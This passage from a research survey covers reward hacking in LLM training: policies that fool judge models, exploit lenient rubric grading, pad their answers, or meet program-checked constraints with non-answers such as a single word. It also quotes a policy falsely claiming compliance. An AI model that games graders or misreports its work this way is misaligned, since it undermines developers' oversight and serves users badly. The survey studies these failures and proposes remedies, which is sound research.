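Neither policy trained against gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1. The small judges were imitations of gpt-oss-120b, so it is not very surprising that what fooled them also fooled the original. The success with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence that the policies can fool unfamiliar judges, because GPT-4.1 came from a different training process and had a different prompt, and the benchmark's requests differed from those used in training. For the policy trained on single scores, the grading format was also new.

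The hand-built constant responses for AlpacaEval transferred much less well. This may be because they relied on one template's layout or on strings that affected only one judge, whereas an invented requirement is ordinary language that any judge can misread.

Policies can also learn transferable errors without any invented rules. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3-4B model answer GSM8K problems, judge its own answers without a reference, and train on its own preferences. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy at about 20%. The model's own judge went from accepting 71.6% of all answers to accepting 93.8%, while accuracy did not improve.

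Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had not been used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |

Acceptance rose for every judge, but by only 9 points for Llama. The judges were all lenient already, so much of the apparent transfer was there before training. A panel that required three model families to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

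These answers were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes and no obvious tricks, so a filter for self-praise or invented rules would remove nothing. On average, the answers that fooled the judge became shorter with training.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the response lowered its false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though it could see the response. Telling it to recompute the solution left the rate at 71.9%. The judge could solve most of these problems, and an error in the response could pass only if the judge made the same one.

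GPT-4.1 also wrote its own answer first on Arena-Hard-V2 and was still fooled. In Zhou's experiment, the maths problems each had one answer to match and the responses left the question unchanged, whereas the Llama policy's response changed what the judge thought the question was. For open-ended requests, it would probably be safer to have the judge write its answer before it is shown the response, though Liu and colleagues did not try this.

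### Agreement and results in training

Before training the policies, the researchers measured how closely each small judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 ordinary responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They also trained several variants of the judges. Some reasoning judges skipped the imitation stage and learned only through GRPO. Others imitated shorter reasoning, and one non-reasoning judge received a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt.

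| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium length | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
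| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, short | 79.9 | Worse reward hacking than with medium length |

Someone choosing a training judge by its agreement figure would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics, which had the highest. That judge led to reward hacking, while one almost four points lower did not, at least by gpt-oss-120b's scores. The two versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge differed by less than a point, yet only one of them led to reward hacking.

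The successful judges had all been trained at length to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising the reasoning, and not only the score, can be critical. Another possible explanation is that these judges also copied gpt-oss-120b's blind spots, so that whatever fooled the small judge fooled the large one too. The other judges had different weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b could detect when a policy exploited them. If so, imitating the reasoning did not prevent reward hacking in the Llama policy and only hid it from the gold standard. Having people or an unrelated judge grade every policy in the table would help show which explanation is right.

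*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar disconnect with two reasoning judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks of judge accuracy. The researchers trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on independent tests that included instruction following, while the other kept improving.

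Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to judges reaching correct verdicts for bad reasons. In their example, a judge rightly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but does so because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on that judge would learn to write bullet points. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts, 37% to 62% had unsound reasons, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B and 16% to 41% for gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard in the Meta and Yale study. Gemini 3 Pro assessed the reasons by comparing them with reference reasons it had written itself. Its own very low figures therefore mean little, but this method doesn't obviously favour either of the two training judges.

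*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges on creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but judges that only gave an answer produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. This supports the point about agreement but contradicts the apparent advantage of reasoning judges in training.

The two results may be compatible. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO, and in the Meta and Yale study the reasoning judges trained only with GRPO also failed. Raychev and colleagues' main results compare each policy's best checkpoints, so they provide less evidence about what happens when training continues. They also depend on a single learned evaluator, and a limited follow-up with another was inconclusive.

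Accuracy figures are more useful when no training takes place, because the policy has no chance to learn what the grader scores highly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses. In reinforcement learning, the trained policy's performance also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model lineage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do little harm in training and some even help. Measures weighted by harm usually tracked the trained model's performance better, but the correlation could still be weak.

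Measuring a judge on the policy's own responses also helps. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on GSM8K against eight judges that saw no reference answer. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it rates a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC tended to accept fewer wrong answers later. Across 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and how deeply the policy fooled the judge was −0.69.

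The relationship was loose, though. With the smaller policy, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.89, Llama-3.1-8B 0.84 and OLMo-2-7B 0.83. Late in training, they accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the policy's wrong answers. Accuracy on held-out problems didn't rise by more than four percentage points on average in any of the 12 pairings, although acceptance rose wherever Wang recorded it. The smaller policy gained little even when its reward came from the correct answers, so the judges were not the cause of its flat accuracy.

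### How far the result extends

Only the Llama policies did this well on Arena-Hard-V2. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies, which were trained in the same way, to the starting models. The strategy took hold only after about 1,000 steps, in runs that used 64 data-centre GPUs for around five days. By default, training did not penalise drift from the original model, and the researchers tested such a penalty only with a non-reasoning judge. A developer who used this penalty or stopped training earlier might never see the strategy.

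The evidence for how often the policy refused is also limited. It comes only from the roughly 100 responses the researchers read, and they report no refusal rate for the test prompts or for Arena-Hard-V2. Without human ratings, it is also unclear how much the policy really improved before the late acceleration.

Such discoveries seem to depend heavily on chance. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs with four models and four mixtures of rewards. In one run, after about 400 steps, Qwen3-4B suddenly began to write structured answers with headings, bullet points and invented background sections. On a factual test not used in training, GPT-4o, the training judge, marked 31.3% of its answers correct, up from 5.3% for the original model, though only 6.7% contained the right answer.

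Su then had GPT-4o add similar formatting to the original model's answers without changing their content, which raised their score from 5.3% to 17.3%. The judge therefore had this weakness from the start, but only one of the 16 runs exploited it. No run did so after Su switched to a much shorter judge prompt, but one case in 16 runs is too few to show that the new prompt was the reason.

Larger models exploit judges too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems at Google DeepMind, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The reward rose while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When the same model also played a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer.

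A critic might also have pointed out that no rule forbade the essay, but nobody has tried using a critic against the Llama policy's strategy. Critics can fool judges too. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem.

No one appears to have repeated the Meta and Yale experiment or tested the Llama policies' responses on judges from 2026. The two large judges that the policies fooled both date from 2025. Researchers still use Arena-Hard-V2 to measure progress, now with newer judges. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, reports gains on the benchmark's 500 hard prompts with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

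## Rubric scores that rise while independent checks do not

Invented rules and claims of compliance work by influencing the judge, but a policy can also earn undeserved credit with ordinary answers. A lenient judge marks some of a rubric's many criteria as met when the response only comes close, and training then makes these near misses more common. The reward rises, and only a check that doesn't depend on the training judge can show how much of the rise reflects better responses.

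### One judge for training, three for checking

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues ran such a check at the data company Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own list of weighted criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met.

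In each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with gpt-oss-120b. The four runs were otherwise identical. A panel of three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses with the same rubrics and grading prompt. The panel's score counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed that it was.

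The two training judges differed in quality from the start. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together.

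### The exploitation rate

To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

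Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three panel judges reject the criteria with weights of 3 and 1. Two of them also reject the one with a weight of 2, but the third accepts it. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1) / 10, or 40%. The disputed criterion doesn't count, which keeps the estimate low.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
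| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in medicine, the rate for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave these policies higher scores.

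The increase in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level. Some new credit is noise, because the policy writes a new response at each checkpoint and a judge can grade even the same response differently each time. *RAR^2* (2026) had gpt-oss-120b grade each response several times during training on medical conversations and classed more than 40% of the rubric signals as unstable. The exploitation rate can also rise just because real progress has slowed and errors make up a larger share of the remaining new credit. The training reward should then have levelled off too, but with GPT-4o-mini it kept climbing.

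The same split appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the medical policies on 1,000 of these conversations. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450. The prompts, rubrics and judge all differed from those used in training, so peculiarities of the panel are unlikely to have produced the gap.

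### Three kinds of mistaken credit

The researchers sorted 53,447 mistaken credits into three kinds. One of their medical criteria, which can illustrate all three, requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

A response might say that plasma increases more than red cells but leave out the dilution. A judge that accepts this credits a partly met criterion, the most common kind of error (36.0%). Another response might say only that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy. A doctor could infer the reason, and the judge gives credit as if the response had stated it. Such implied content accounted for 34.6% of errors. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, in which the judge accepts a related idea or merely the right topic, such as a remark that pregnancy affects the blood.

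GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policies produced more of the near misses that judges already tended to accept, and did not find a new way to fool them.

The classification has a weakness. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each case under instructions that presupposed the training judge was wrong, so it would also have written one for cases in which the panel was too strict.

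### Judging with and without the rubric

Mistaken credits seem to be only part of the problem, so a better training judge may not be enough to solve it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

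The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with the better judge, gpt-oss-120b, reduced the drop in overall rating. The rating fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini. All four policies still ended up rated below the model they started from.

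However, judges using the rubric-free prompt had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes what the trained policy does. No people compared the responses. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with other models and in more subjects. The table shows how often two rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model.

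| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reversal in medicine holds up, but it isn't general, since both judges preferred the trained policies in writing and dialogue. The science results are a reason for caution about rubric-free judging itself, because a researcher using only one of these judges would have reported either a large improvement or a large decline, depending on the judge.

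The medical result also holds without rubric-free judging. The same study graded the policy on HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the response clearly states that someone needs emergency care. The ordinary rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case.

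### Why rubrics reward long answers

Most rubric criteria give credit for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including facts, disclaimers or stylistic features, while only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. This is partly because it is easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way an answer can be misleading or bloated.

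The policy improved on the presence criteria, which carried most of the weight. The share it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest increase for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became nearly three times as long. When the policy's response to a given prompt came to meet more presence criteria, it also tended to contain more false claims, but the share of its claims that were false did not change. The policy apparently made more errors because it made more claims.

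These are correlations, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing changed it. Training on this reward therefore favors adding names and barely penalizes dropping important advice.

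The researchers attribute this to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. When they grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if every criterion in it was met, the policy regained about a third of what it had lost on the physicians' criteria. AdvancedIF's all-or-nothing rule treats all the criteria as one such group, so nothing can make up for a missed one, but each mistaken "yes" also does more harm.

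Another remedy is to penalise padding. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, point out that a rubric score measures recall, the share of the wanted content that a response contains. They added precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combined the two:

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

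A higher β gives recall more weight. If the reward were recall alone, a response with 80% recall and 20% precision would score higher than one with 60% of each. With β = 1, the first response gets a reward of 0.32 and the second gets 0.60.

They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the policy trained on recall to the original model on only 10.6% of prompts. Adding precision to the reward raised this to 68.0%, while rubric coverage stayed about the same. The judge's prompt came from the Scale AI study, so it favours the qualities that this reward adds, which makes the gain less surprising than it looks. The result still shows that the policy could cover the rubric without the padding.

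Limiting length alone is less reliable. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, answers that were 42% shorter did no better on the physicians' criteria. A better judge doesn't guarantee short answers either. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics with five different judges. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97.0% of responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 42.9% after training with GPT-4o-mini and 4.2% before training.

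All these rubrics concern medicine, science or general writing. Rubrics for system prompts may contain more prohibitions, such as never quoting a price, which would weaken the incentive to add material. None of these studies measured the balance between requirements and prohibitions in rubrics for instruction following.

### A check without a judge

Running three large models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tried a measure based only on the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. It asks whether the policy, without seeing the rubric, writes as it would if it could see it:

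1. Put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response with the rubric in view.
3. Calculate it again for the same response without the rubric.
4. Subtract the second-step figure from the third-step figure and average over all responses.

If the typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 25% without it, the gap is log 0.25 − log 0.50, or about −0.69. As the policy learns what the rubrics require, the gap moves towards zero. The target is how the policy writes at that checkpoint when it can see the rubric. This target was good throughout. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel gave responses written with the rubric in view 0.75 before training and 0.79 to 0.83 afterwards. Without the rubric, the policy never scored above 0.38.

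Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped improving in the middle of training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or very close to it. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops improving. This would have helped only modestly in the medical run, where the panel's score fell by only about 0.02 after its peak.

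The measure can't detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept closing until the end, but the rubric-free judges preferred the original model because the policy had learned to satisfy flawed rubrics.

### Self-play where the right answer is known

In all these studies, a language model still decides whether the training judge was wrong. Maths problems with known solutions avoid this. In a self-play experiment, Zhou trained a Qwen3-4B policy on its own verdicts and checked every final answer against a known solution that neither the policy nor the judge could see. By the end, the judge accepted 94% of answers, though only 20% were correct.

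The possible damage depends on how often the policy is right. If *a* is its accuracy, the judge's pass rate is

$$\text{pass rate} = a \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) + (1-a) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

so the pass rate can exceed the accuracy by at most 1 − *a*. An accuracy of 20% left room for an error of about 80 points, and the actual error was 74. When the policy could reason step by step and got 84% right before training, the error was only 9 points on a related test set. A judge's score is therefore least trustworthy on tasks that the policy usually fails. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed flat and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's reward was responsible.

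Zhou then repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs, Qwen3-4B also judged the answers. The table shows each figure before and after the first round of training.

| Run | Gemma's pass rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers Qwen accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 61.7% |
| 2 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 63.8% |
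| 3 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% | 34.5% → 31.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% | – |
| 5 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% | – |

In three of the five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy did not change significantly. In the other two, neither measure changed much, so a developer who trained only once could easily have concluded that the method was safe.

Taking the stricter of the two judges' verdicts did not close the gap. The share of wrong answers that both judges accepted rose from 32% to 54% in run 1 and to 61% in run 2.

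A stricter version of the remedy from the Qwen experiment worked. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. Qwen3-4B accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers from runs 1 and 2 when shown them, but 1% or less when it solved the problems first. Zhou also used this method as the reward in three runs with the Gemma policy. The false-positive rate stayed near 0.5%, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

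Having a judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the task. In a separate test, judges picked the best of 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. Writing a solution first reduced the overstatement from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion. The method also requires answers that can be checked for a match, which few instructions about tone or content have.

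### Can a panel stand in for the truth?

Requiring three judge models to agree made a panel no better than its members in a test by Mahmoud and colleagues, even though models from different companies should make different mistakes. They compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails. The three members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science.

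GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, which supports treating it as the weaker judge. But gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1, level with the panel, so the panel may often have been wrong when it rejected 15% to 28% of the new credit that gpt-oss-120b gave. The experts marked responses from GPT-4 models, not from trained policies, so we can't tell from their labels how well the panel judges the responses that training produces.

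Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the majority of 100 human annotators supplied the correct label. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges has

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

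effective votes. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this comes to 2.18. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a similar dataset, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The correlation was 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.59 between GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.52 between GPT-4o and Gemini. By Kohli's formula, these three judges would have about 1.4 effective votes. They come from the same companies as the Scale AI panel, though these models are older and the task is different.

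People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the errors may be matters of opinion. Factual claims leave less room for disagreement. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small judges true claims and false versions with a changed number or name. All three judges accepted the same claim with a changed number 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the same claim with a changed name 18.1 times as often. When the judges also received a trusted reference text, they never unanimously accepted a false claim.

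A panel of judges is easier to fool when it is used for training, because the policy can search for errors the judges share. Zhou trained the Qwen policy with judges from three model families and rewarded a response only if all three accepted it. The share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

Disagreement between judges is still useful. In the Berkeley experiment by Liu and colleagues, a policy trained on the average score of two judges scored 0.307 on HealthBench, while policies trained on just one of the judges scored 0.296 and 0.338. When they ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. But this only removes errors that one judge makes and the other doesn't.

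A panel can therefore expose a weak judge, as it did with GPT-4o-mini, but its agreement is poor evidence that a response is right. An outside benchmark graded by a language model can fail in the same way. When Wang and colleagues added a bonus for self-praise, the policy's score fell by eight points on IFBench, which uses programs to check responses, but went from 10.3 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge.

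## Program-checked constraints met by responses that do not answer

Yoon and colleagues found that models graded or trained only by programs could pass the checks without answering the request. Grading by program wherever possible therefore has its own weakness, although it is unaffected by self-praise and would seem to avoid most of the problems with judges.

### What IFBench scores

For most IFBench prompts, Pyatkin and colleagues took a message that a real user had sent to a chatbot and added one or two constraints that a short Python program can check. The program checks only whether the response meets the constraint. If the user wants an explanation and the constraint is to include exactly five numbers, any response with exactly five numbers passes.

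Yoon and colleagues gave a prompt of this kind to DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the frontier models they tested. Without the constraint, the model wrote a proper explanation, which three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. With the constraint, it returned "No." followed by the digits 0 to 4. This response got full credit on IFBench, but the judges rated it 2.00.

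Every model in this comparison did well on the requests alone and worse when the requests came with constraints. The models that satisfied the most constraints tended to lose the most quality.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. One IFBench constraint requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, another bans spaces, and two tell the model not to answer the request. The judges rated each response against the request without its constraint, so a model that obeyed these instructions would get a low rating. But an explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers, so DeepSeek's response could have met its constraint and still answered the request.

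### Training on program checks

Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen the problem in 2025, when they used program checks as the reward for training Tülu 3 8B. The model's IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. They also published part of a response to a maths problem about flower prices, and the excerpt repeats the required keywords in bold over and over.

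Yoon and colleagues repeated this kind of training on five model configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. They used 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints that a response met. The average IFBench score rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the average quality rating given by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in every configuration.

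The difficulty of meeting the constraints does not explain the whole drop in quality. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the starting model had failed the check and the trained model passed, but it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that both models passed, where the starting model had already met the constraint with a better answer. One of these prompts asked for an explanation of a Python function, with no word used more than five times. The starting model passed with a three-sentence explanation rated 7, while the trained model passed with the single word "config", rated 1.

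The program checked the constraint correctly, since "config" does meet it. A grader can therefore have a false-positive rate of zero on the constraints and still cause reward hacking, because the reward doesn't measure whether the response answers the request.

In another example, the trained policy claimed to have followed the instruction. Asked to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, it wrote one sentence about physics and then "Every sentence ends with an emoji." No judge had rewarded this claim, and the starting model had written the same sentence at the end of a longer answer. A claim of compliance therefore doesn't prove that a policy learned to make it from a lenient judge.

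The public OLMo 3 models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints, each from before and after reinforcement learning that included program-checked instructions. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality answers. The training also covered other tasks, so this comparison can't show that the program checks caused the drop in quality.

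*LIFT* reports a separate replication that doesn't depend on quality ratings. Researchers at AI21 Labs trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the program-checked training constraints published with IFBench. The median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered "China" and received the full reward.

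### A reward for plausible answers

Yoon and colleagues propose a repair called CaLIF, which starts from Bayes' rule. If *x* is the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a response, then

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every response, so the best response has the highest sum of the first two. The first term represents whether the response meets the constraints, and program checks stand in for it. The second is how likely the response would be if the model had seen only the request. Training on program checks omits the second term. The response "config" gets a perfect score on the first term, but it is an unlikely reply to someone who wants a function explained.

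To estimate the missing term, the researchers use the average log-probability per token that the starting model, π, assigns to the response when it sees only the request:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{\text{number of tokens in } y}$$

Simply rewarding a higher value created a new shortcut. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, and Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive responses. CaLIF instead rewards values within a band:

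1. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without.
2. Both answers get a likelihood score that takes only the request into account. The score of the constrained answer, ℓ₀, is the lower limit of the band, and that of the unconstrained answer, ℓ₁, is the upper limit.
3. During training, each new response gets a likelihood score in the same way. If *r* is the share of constraints it meets, its reward is

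$$
R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The lower limit reserves the bonus for responses that suit the request at least as well as the starting model's constrained answer. The upper limit assumes that anything more predictable than an ordinary, unconstrained answer is probably padding. (If the lower limit happens to be above the upper one, there is no bonus, and responses above the upper limit still get nothing.)

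Suppose the band runs from −1.6 to −0.8 and three responses meet all their constraints. A normal answer at −1.2 gets 1.1, a one-word answer at −5 gets 1, and a repetitive one at −0.5 gets 0.

The bonus can matter even though it is small and the one-word answer still earns 1, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. If all eight responses in a group meet the constraints and four of them fall within the band, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, which become advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four had passed and four had failed. The bonus matters much less in groups where some responses fail the checks.

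### What the repair achieved

With CaLIF, the average IFBench score rose from 26.98% to 34.64% and quality stayed about the same, at 4.59. Constraint satisfaction improved less than half as much as it did with plain training. On prompts that went from fail to pass, quality fell by 0.28 points, compared with 2.05 under plain training.

Results for Qwen3-1.7B show why the band needs both limits:

| Reward | IFBench | Quality | Average tokens |
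|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Program checks only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Program checks and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Band without lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| Band without upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| Full band | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did not work as a substitute. When the penalty was strong enough to restore quality to 3.98, the IFBench score was only 23.00%.

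The researchers also tested the policies on FollowBench, ComplexBench and the single-message part of AdvancedIF, whose rubrics cover content as well as form. Across nine measures and five configurations, CaLIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, and plain training beat them in 14. The comparisons aren't independent, because some measures summarise the same verdicts, but the difference is large. Plain training beat CaLIF in only four comparisons, all on ComplexBench's format measure, which is the closest to what the programs had rewarded.

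*LIFT* also found that gains from plain training did not carry over to other benchmarks. The policy trained this way gained 16 points on IFBench but lost 1.8 on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench.

A judge model could decide which responses get the bonus, instead of the likelihood band. Yoon and colleagues tried this with two configurations, with either the starting model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. Training with the larger judge led to the highest quality ratings in both cases, perhaps partly because that judge used the same prompt as the final evaluation. CaLIF did better than both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. It also doesn't require running a second model during training.

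### Who rated the answers

Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings. Their quality ratings come from language-model judges, the kind of grader that program checks were supposed to replace, so the case against program checks depends on those judges. Three judges rated the frontier models, but judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. The training results rely on a single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol.

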